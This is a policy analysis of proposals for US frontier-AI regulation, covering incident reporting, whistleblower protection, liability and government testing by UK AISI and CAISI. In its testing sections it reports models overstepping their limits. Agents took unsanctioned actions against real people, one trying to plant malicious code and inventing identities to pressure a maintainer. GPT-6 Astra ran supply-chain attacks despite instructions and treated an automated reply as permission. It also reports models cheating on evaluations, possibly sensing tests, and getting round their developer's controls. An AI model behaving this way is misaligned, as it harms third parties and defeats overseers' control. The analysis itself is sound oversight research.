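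ARI modeled its reporting rules on those of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires listed firms to file quarterly accounts and separate notices of major events. If automation changed materially between two quarterly filings, the developer would have four business days to notify the government. The public would see only summaries, and only of the filings on safety, evaluation and oversight, because the rest could reveal commercial secrets. The rules would punish developers for knowingly false filings, but never for a truthful disclosure alone.

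A government that received the same figures from every developer each quarter could at least see whether human review was keeping up. The figures would not be enough to show whether AI research is accelerating, because a company could give agents a large share of its computation and get mediocre results, or a small share and make a breakthrough. ARI leaves measurement rules to the regulator. It still has to define a "material" change, because the four-day deadline will mean little until companies know what triggers it.

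### Severe risks and reportable incidents

OpenAI uses the term "severe risk" to decide what companies must evaluate and what employees may safely report, but never defines it. Congress could borrow the states' definition of catastrophic risk, as Anthropic recommends, and OpenAI's request to build on state law suggests it would accept that. But the states' definition covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. It would not cover an attack in which a criminal directed a model step by step to shut down a power network, even if the damage exceeded $1 billion. All four blueprints treat help with cyberattacks as a central danger, so a federal law would need to include attacks that people direct.

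State law defines "critical safety incident" more firmly, but narrowly. The states count unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. They also count harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal the most capable model's weights, and the theft would not be reportable until someone was hurt. Anthropic would make the theft itself reportable.

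OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which models got round the company's own controls, is a good test of these definitions. Unless someone was hurt or the damage was enormous, the state laws would require a report only if the incident counted as deception of the developer. They also make an exception for evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue about whether it applied. Anthropic's definition has the same weakness, since loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's definition includes "dangerous model behavior" without requiring an injury, but it covers only incidents "involving deployed models". The Hugging Face incident happened during internal tests, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under its own proposal.

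Congress could define reportable incidents clearly without requiring an injury. It could list specific events, such as the theft of weights or a model gaining access to a computer outside its test environment, and require a report whether or not anyone was harmed. The drafters' best defence of relying on injury is that it is easy to recognise, while a broad phrase such as "dangerous model behavior" could produce hundreds of trivial reports or years of argument about what it means. Khan cites as a precedent the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, the government still had no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

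### Internal use, redactions and whistleblowers

The Hugging Face incident also shows why a law should cover models that the public cannot use. The state laws do this in part by requiring large developers to manage the risks of internal use in their frameworks and to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, whereas New York and Illinois require the regulator to agree to it. Developers must produce the more detailed transparency report only when they make the model available to others. ARI would treat internal use as deployment, so the same minimum standards would apply before and after release.

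Developers also decide what the public may read, because the state laws let them make redactions that are "necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Khan argues that categories like these are broad enough to cover almost anything. She proposes that companies file an unredacted copy with a regulator and that someone have the power to settle disputes. The state laws do require developers to describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy permits, and to keep the full text for five years, so a court could examine it later. Anthropic proposes a quicker check, in which an outside evaluator would read the full risk report and publish an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate.

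Employees may be the only people able to report a problem that the public cannot see. California and Illinois prohibit retaliation against staff who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. In California, an employee who sues need only show that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

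These sections protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the same danger would have to rely on general whistleblower law. Anthropic proposes covering all employees and contractors, which is an improvement because contractors may also see how a company tests its models. Khan criticises OpenAI's version because terms such as "safety failures" are too vague for a retaliation case. Congress could address this by copying the state laws' standard, which protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe there is a danger, even if the belief turns out to be wrong.

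### Open-weight models

Khan argues that OpenAI's incident reporting would in effect exempt open-weight models, because a developer can't see what happens to a model once anyone can download it. She is right about monitoring, but a law can still impose duties before release. The state laws define deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying", which closely describes an open release. A large developer would therefore have to publish its risk assessment by the day it released the weights. The public can also report incidents, so the state need not depend entirely on the developer.

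The law is harder to apply to people who alter an open model after its release. California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more computation than the threshold. A small group that downloaded a frontier model and removed its safeguards would use only a tiny fraction of that amount, so it would probably have no duties. A threshold low enough to include the group would also cover thousands of harmless projects. For open models, the law therefore has to have most of its practical effect before release.

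### Liability without a standard of care

If a model contributes to a disaster, the victims may want to sue the developer. OpenAI says the law should "preserve accountability for severe harms" and should not give companies a blanket *safe harbour*, meaning protection from liability for those that meet certain conditions. Khan calls this a stance rather than a standard. Courts usually decide liability by asking whether the defendant's conduct met a *standard of care*, the level of caution that the law expects. OpenAI refers only to the severity of the harm, and does not say how careful a developer must be, who could sue, or whether following the federal rules would count as evidence of care.

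Suppose a criminal uses a model to disable a hospital's computers and patients die. Under ordinary negligence law, the families would have to not only prove harm but also show that the developer had failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by releasing the model without testing its hacking ability. The best reply to Khan is that state courts already apply this standard, so Congress need not invent one. Anthropic's and ARI's plans take this approach. Under both, complying with the federal rules would give a developer neither immunity from liability under state law nor a presumption against it. California and New York also leave existing remedies in place. New York's and Illinois's acts create no new right for individuals to sue, but victims could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

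This reply works only if Congress leaves those claims alone. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a rival bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, includes a safe harbour. It would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. If the hospital deaths counted as critical harms, the families would lose even if they proved that the developer had been careless.

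## Why should a government test advanced AI itself?

Most of the duties in the state laws and the blueprints require developers to write documents about their own models. An official who cannot test a model can check whether a risk assessment arrived on time, but not whether it is right. Supporters of public testing also argue that a company should not be the only judge of its own product, and that governments have secret knowledge about weapons and attackers that companies lack. They add that the public never sees some of the most important models, because companies use them only internally.

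Much of the published evidence comes from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its results give good support to the arguments about measurement and self-assessment, but rather less to the other two.

### Measurement before regulation

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments should measure AI, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic. They pointed out that governments track inflation to manage the economy and traffic to plan roads, but had no comparable figures for AI and mostly convened experts when a problem came up. Without public measurement, they predicted, companies would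 release harmful products that officials had no tools to address, and surprised legislators would pass hurried, imprecise laws. They also expected companies to pay for measurements that suited their own interests.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do the core of this work in-house. Staff who work close to policymakers are more likely to measure what policymakers need, and can advise other departments. A government that owns its tools can reuse them without going back to a contractor.

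Face recognition offers a precedent for government testing. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that systems from five companies performed unevenly across genders and skin types. The next year the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, evaluated more than a hundred systems and found significant demographic disparities. Outside researchers had drawn attention to the problem, but a public body could measure it across much of the market.

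The 2021 proposal asked for less access than those of 2026. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark said that governments would test what any customer could buy and would not seek privileged access to company information. OpenAI now wants CAISI to examine the most capable models before release, and UK AISI already receives unreleased versions with some safeguards switched off. Access before release matters most for dangerous capabilities, because officials who start testing on release day have no head start on attackers.

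### Three simulated networks

UK AISI's best-known tests use *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, and UK AISI estimates the full attack would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

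A month later, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, two equally capable versions would differ by at least this much by chance about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never finished it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 3 of 10 on The Last Ones, up from 2 of 10 in an earlier test described in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

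Neither range had defenders, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

UK AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to success. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, it expected that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. On 1 December it announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

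| Range | Model | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May result | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

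The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also faster and cheaper to run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The test was still easier than a real attack in several ways. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team, and one group of standard Windows defences was off for technical reasons. Because of a set-up error, the models also started further inside the network than UK AISI intended. The test therefore shows little about how well a model could get in from outside, although the error does not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed and the other two succeeded if it applied to every model. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, warned against treating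 the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

### An immature science

A reasonable objection to public testing is that nobody yet knows how to do it well. Khan says there are no agreed methods for evaluating even cyber and weapons capabilities. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, adds that benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

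UK AISI's estimates of the speed of AI progress are still changing substantially. It tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over two years, tasks would become 8 times as long at the first rate and about 34 times as long at the second. A legislator who had planned around the November estimate would have learned within three months that it greatly understated the pace of progress.

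Even the revised figure rests on little evidence for the longest tasks. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and UK AISI timed few people on them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so these tasks can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. UK AISI also limited each model's computing on these tasks to keep scores comparable, which it admits understates what the models can do.

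Models can also make testing harder by cheating, which UK AISI defines as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach a goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model UK AISI examined tried to cheat at least some of the time in its cyber evaluations, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. A tester may mistake cheating for skill unless someone reads the record of the run.

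These faults are good reasons not to write a single test score into a statute, but weaker reasons for a government to have no testers, because UK AISI found many of them by running the tests itself. An official who received only a company's score would have little idea how much computing power the company had let the model use or whether the model had cheated.

Governments can also use the same skills to test foreign models. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that it trailed the leading closed US models on cyber capability (UK AISI, 2026). American officials have an interest in finding Chinese models inferior, so British involvement adds some credibility, although Britain is a US ally.

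In separate work on open-weight models, UK AISI found that two Chinese systems, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. This research is close to what Whittlestone and Clark had in mind, since testers can study an open model without its developer's cooperation.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, used UK AISI's estimate of how far open models lag to predict that they would probably match GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. UK AISI had cautioned that its comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps. Haigh's forecast does leave room for error, because Astra came out in September 2026 and open models could take a year to match it and still do so in 2027.

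### A government test that went wrong

In July 2026 a UK AISI evaluation affected people outside the laboratory. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models worked on two cyber ranges. The testers had given the models live internet access because human attackers have it, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability.

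Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

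Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how either model behaves in general, because the runs were not independent. Most of the misbehavior came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used material it had left behind.

UK AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, the instructions misled the agent into believing that it had to exceed its limits to solve the task, although other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do with the internet. UK AISI admits that it should have reconsidered open access sooner as models improved. Its staff stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert on 28 July, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

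The incident suggests that a public laboratory is not automatically safe. But companies and their contractors had similar failures the same summer, including the Hugging Face incident during OpenAI's internal tests. Anthropic reports that, in its case, a configuration error connected Claude to the open internet after Claude had been told it was in a simulation. For all of these testers, a realistic test of a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous. UK AISI has since introduced live monitoring, additional checks that tasks are solvable, and a rule that staff must justify internet access each time.

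### A second opinion

Developers usually know their models best because they have the training records and can study a model for months. They also sometimes reach conclusions that cost them money. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company's own investigation rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyber capability after the model broke out of a web browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.

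But OpenAI and the government reported very different results on whether Astra stays within its instructions. OpenAI concluded that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in one simulation, Astra received 34 of the more serious flags across 54,218 tasks and Sol received 73.

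UK AISI studied a rarer and more serious kind of misbehaviour, the *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker reaches a target by corrupting software that the target relies on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an unauthorised attack of this kind, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. UK AISI ran the whole test in a simulation, with the cyber filters off. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope.

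Both sets of results can be correct, because a model may behave better on average across thousands of ordinary tasks and worse in one unusual situation. An outside tester is useful here mainly because it tests for something different, whether or not the company reported its own results honestly.

Astra often requested permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never requested permission. A company deciding how much to let an agent do without supervision would need to know this, but a simple pass mark would not show it.

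In UK AISI's view, the main limitation is that Astra may have realised it was in a simulation. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may decide that nothing is real and do things it would not do to actual people. The July incident shows that attempts of this kind can happen on the live internet, but UK AISI could not establish when those agents understood that their targets were real.

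The problem is less serious for tests of ability. A model that solves Zero Energy has the skill, whatever it believed about its surroundings. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model might be hiding its ability or might only need more time. Hiding the test from the model is also difficult. In another UK AISI experiment, an AI agent inside a closed test environment identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite initial countermeasures.

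Private organisations already do much of this work. Anthropic has given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate its incidents, including confidential conversations with employees. UK AISI itself planned to have METR review the July incident. Irregular, a private tester, runs models against current commercial software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates on the easiest challenges of 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63% for Astra.

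The power to compel access, rather than technical skill, is therefore what distinguishes a public tester, but a government has that power only if legislators grant it. METR's agreement with Anthropic ran initially for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension, so Anthropic can decline to continue. UK AISI has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary arrangements, so its position is closer to METR's than its official status suggests.

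### Secret knowledge and its misuse

Classified information could greatly improve tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. Testers have to judge whether a model's answer contains the details that matter, and a company's staff cannot check the answer against classified files. An intelligence agency may also know which tools foreign hackers already have, and so whether a model would add to their abilities.

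OpenAI's blueprint cites this advantage as a reason to build up CAISI. Khan accepts that this knowledge exists, but says the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use it in model tests do not exist in usable form. She adds that sharing secrets between agencies may be harder than gathering them. She also thinks OpenAI's premise supports evaluation by the government itself more than it supports OpenAI's plan for CAISI to develop its methods with industry.

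Britain has used some state expertise. The NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the security design of the Zero Energy range. But a private US company, SpecterOps, helped build the range, and its published defences are ordinary commercial security measures. The public results do not show that secret knowledge improved the test. Such knowledge would probably matter more for biological and nuclear weapons, where a government could not safely publish the details.

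That secrecy also makes misuse harder to detect. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it has an obvious use for a model that can do the same, and its director decides which models Trump's June order covers. Officials could also use what they learn to pressure a company.

*GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog commentary, reports that two departments treated Anthropic differently in the same week of September. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said he trusted the company, which had "done what we asked". The Pentagon still called it a "supply chain risk", a label it applied in March after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Neither statement shows that anyone misused a test result, but a government in open dispute with a company should not be the only party to see the evidence about that company's models.

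Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, favour more state capacity but warn against creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. Publication offers some protection because it lets outsiders challenge a government's conclusions. UK AISI publishes many of its methods and reported its own errors in July, whereas the White House commissioned classified benchmarks that outsiders cannot challenge in this way.

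### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a model to write code and run experiments for months before customers see it, and may never release it. Fist and colleagues observe that much of the best information about automated AI research remains inside companies. *The Closing Window* warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

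Government laboratories cannot test a model they have not heard of, so officials first need reports from developers. Fist and colleagues point to the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, which would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Government testers could then check these summaries. For example, if a company reported that its internal model could not carry out a research project unaided, testers could give the model a project and see how far it got.

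There is little public evidence that this works in practice, because UK AISI's main cyber results in 2026 concern models that companies had announced or were preparing to release. But in its work on Mythos Preview, the newer version completed a cyber range that the earlier version had failed to complete, even though no new model had been launched. A government that tests only at launch could therefore miss an important change.

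### Effects on releases and safeguards

UK AISI's results have influenced official advice. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC told organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. The findings also reached the Prime Minister before publication, according to a Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

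The effect of government testing on safeguards is harder to separate from the companies' own efforts. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that UK AISI works directly with developers to find and fix weaknesses. It also said that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, although every system they tested remained vulnerable. Companies had their own reasons to improve these protections, so it is unknown how much the government contributed. In the United States, the clearest sign of influence is Altman's remark that OpenAI made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 during the government's review.

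Examples of a published government test stopping a release are even harder to find. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public two weeks before UK AISI announced the Zero Energy results. OpenAI said that UK AISI had examined a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, but this does not establish that the test prompted the stricter safeguards. Before GPT-6 Astra launched, UK AISI had observed it attempting supply-chain attacks in a simulation. OpenAI still released the model, with safeguards in place that UK AISI had switched off for its tests.

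## What would it take to build a capable public evaluator?

OpenAI wants CAISI to become the federal government's main tester of frontier models. In its blueprint, OpenAI accepts that the centre is not ready and asks Congress to supply what it lacks before making its tests compulsory. In late 2026 CAISI had respected researchers and testing agreements with five leading companies, but its funding was about $10 million a year and it had no permanent director.

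### Three names in three years

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became its first director in February 2024 and left a year later, soon after Trump returned to office.

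Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganised the institute in June 2025 and removed "safety" from its name. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Its mandate shifted towards national security and foreign models, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), followed Trump's September 2026 order on terminology. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains that the order covers websites and official communications but not statutes.

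CAISI's changes of director probably did more damage than its changes of name. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026 and lost the job four days later. The White House removed him after realising where he had worked, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him and resigned after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. CAISI reports directly to the NIST director, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, so Raman was overseeing his own work there. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISI still had no permanent leader.

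### A legal basis

OpenAI asks Congress to establish CAISI permanently and set out its powers in law. CAISI's current tasks come from Lutnick's announcement and Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which gave it 17. IFP notes that the plan uses "should" rather than "shall", so it is not binding. A future secretary could reshape or close the centre as easily as Lutnick renamed it.

The bill that has moved furthest is the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House Science Committee advanced it on 25 June 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would write CAISI's current functions into law, slightly raise the center's funding and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. It still needs to pass the full House and the Senate.

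Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that a statute would help protect CAISI from political influence. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but one that only named it and listed its functions would not have prevented what happened in 2026. The White House removed a director and, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. Congress could also require CAISI to publish each assessment with secret material removed, and require the president to explain a director's dismissal to Congress, as presidents already must when they dismiss inspectors general.

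CAISI still publishes some of its work. It released preliminary findings on Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July, and under its newest name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. Under the same name, NIST has also announced guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation. The missing reports therefore seem to be mainly those on American models.

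### Money

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The 2026 amount was a ceiling, since the text Federal Budget IQ quotes allows "up to" $10 million. CAISI also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across government. The loan was spread over 2025 and 2026, bringing the 2026 budget to about $15 million.

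| Budget | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI's appropriation, 2024 to 2026 | $10 million |
| CAISI's 2026 budget with the loan | About $15 million |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a limited CAISI | $26 million |
| White House request for 2027 | $27 million |
| UK AISI | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| IFP's estimate for an equipped CAISI | $84 million |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million |

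Without new money, CAISI would lose a third of its budget when the loan ends. The 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, but on 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft of the Commerce Department's spending bill.

The $100 million comes from the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft devotes an early section to CAISI. Even if Congress passed it, CAISI would not automatically receive the money. The bill would *authorise* spending, which sets the amount Congress may provide, but Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate *appropriation*.

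Accounts differ on why H.R. 9363 offers only a fifth as much. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a procedural rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. FedScoop reports that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Both explanations may be true. Party disagreement does not seem to have been the obstacle, since Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said she would have supported the larger sum.

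IFP has made the most detailed estimate of what CAISI needs. It assumes a full cost of about $350,000 per employee, adds 10% for overheads, then 18% for contractors and computing. On these assumptions, $84 million would pay for roughly 185 people, $26 million for fewer than 60, and the 2026 budget of $15 million for about 33. The $26 million version could run basic tests for weapons, cyber and foreign-influence risks, but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries.

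IFP's $84 million estimate is close to what Britain spends, but this is weak evidence for it, because IFP used UK AISI's staffing as one of its benchmarks. IFP also consulted evaluation organisations, some of which might win contracts from a better-funded CAISI. The estimate covers only the tasks in Trump's Action Plan, whereas OpenAI would add compulsory testing before release, certification of private assessors, grants to new assessment organisations and measurement of recursive self-improvement. If $84 million is about right for the Action Plan's tasks, Obernolte's $100 million may be too low for OpenAI's version.

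The administration could provide much of this without waiting for Congress. IFP says NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion and that managers can redirect roughly 70% of it. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of that redirectable money, leaving less for NIST's other laboratories.

IFP also favors the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a charitable foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work. The foundation could pay for fellowships and joint projects, but IFP would still have Congress fund CAISI's core work. This separation matters because an AI company should not be able to pay the people who test its models, even indirectly.

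### Staff and pay

CAISI needs people who could build frontier models or attack them, and they can find well-paid work elsewhere. Transformer reports that the centre is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety and a former OpenAI researcher. But according to NIST's careers page, last updated on 30 September 2026, none of the six teams listed is hiring. The teams include cyber, chemistry and biology, and frontier assessment.

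Most federal professionals are paid on the General Schedule, a pay scale whose top rate in Washington was $195,200 in 2025. NIST can already pay some senior scientists more, and IFP thinks it would have to do the same for team leaders. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House Science Committee that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

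OpenAI recommends hiring powers like those used by CHIPS for America, the Commerce Department programme that subsidises semiconductor factories. Ordinary federal hiring can take months because managers must classify the post, advertise it, rank the applicants and apply preferences for military veterans. The CHIPS Act of 2022 let the Commerce Secretary appoint scientific, engineering and professional staff outside those rules and set their pay individually. With similar powers, a manager who found a suitable cyber researcher could make an offer without running a competition.

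The same law limits pay under this power to the Vice President's total salary, a little under $300,000. This is about 50% more than the top General Schedule rate, but a frontier company can add shares that may be worth far more. The CHIPS power also covers only 25 appointments. Giving CAISI the same power would help at its present size, but it would cover fewer than one in seven of the staff at an equipped CAISI, so Congress would also need to raise the limit on appointments.

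OpenAI also proposes a "tour of duty", in which an experienced researcher works for the government for a limited time, and Kratsios favours this too. Someone unwilling to spend a whole career in government may accept lower pay for two years, and would arrive with recent knowledge of how companies build models. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* describes some ways CAISI can already bring in outsiders, including guest researchers and work with non-profits. The drawback of tours of duty is that CAISI would constantly lose people who had just learned how to run its tests.

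### The revolving door

Short tours also make conflicts of interest more likely. An OpenAI engineer who spends two years at CAISI before returning to the company might be lenient with OpenAI's models or harsh with a competitor's while in government, and she would see how the competitor's unreleased systems work. OpenAI's proposal for tours of duty does not specify how the government should prevent these conflicts.

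Federal law already addresses part of this problem by requiring *recusal*, or staying out of a case in which one has an interest. An employee commits a crime if she works on a matter that directly affects her own finances or those of a company she has arranged to join. The engineer could not test OpenAI's models if the company had promised her old job back or she still owned its shares. She might also have to avoid competitors' models if a bad result for them would predictably benefit OpenAI. Even if she had cut all financial ties, ethics rules would generally keep her away from cases involving OpenAI for a year.

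Under *cooling-off periods*, senior officials may not lobby their former department for a year after leaving, and no former official may ever represent a company to the government in a specific case they handled personally. These rules restrict lobbying but not employment, so a tester could leave CAISI and immediately start work at a frontier company. The law prohibits former testers from disclosing trade secrets they learned in government, but they would almost certainly remember which approaches had worked for a competitor.

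A longer ban on joining the companies would reduce this risk, but it would also discourage the people CAISI most wants. Paying staff during the ban would make it fairer, at some cost. A more practical first step would be to publish each recusal and include at least one tester with no connection to the developer in every evaluation. Even this is difficult with a few dozen staff because, as Khan notes, there are only about five frontier laboratories they could have come from.

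The cases of Burns and Kelly show the problem of people moving between AI developers and the institute in both directions. If the Post's account is right, the White House removed Burns for having worked at Anthropic. Recusing him from Anthropic's cases would have been a narrower remedy, although having a director who cannot supervise tests of a leading developer's models would seriously handicap the institute. Kelly joined Anthropic after leaving the institute, which the rules allow.

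### Clearances and classified computers

To use the government's classified knowledge in its tests, CAISI would need staff with security clearances, data from the agencies that hold it, and computers on which the staff could work with that data.

Employees must be US citizens, which makes them easier to clear but excludes many AI researchers. Clearances can take months, so a researcher on a two-year tour might spend much of it waiting. OpenAI's proposal would address the shortage by having other agencies provide people who already know about cyber, biological and nuclear threats. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce already brings such people together, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. But having a taskforce does not settle who may share which files with whom, which is part of the gap Khan identified.

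Classified computing is necessary because some test questions are secret. If an evaluator asked a model running on the developer's ordinary servers about a real weakness in a nuclear weapon design, the question would reach people and machines not cleared to hold it. The government would have to run the model on computers isolated from public networks, in a secured building, with cleared operators. The developer would then have to hand over its most valuable secret, the model's weights, or provide its own government-approved secure computers.

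OpenAI would let CAISI build such a system, share another agency's or use a commercial provider's. Sharing looks the most realistic, partly because the Energy Department already has national security laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. IFP's estimate for an equipped CAISI leaves less than $6 million a year for all computing. That would be plenty for ordinary tests, since a typical run on even UK AISI's hardest cyber range costs a few hundred dollars at most. But it would cover only a small part of the cost of a classified data centre.

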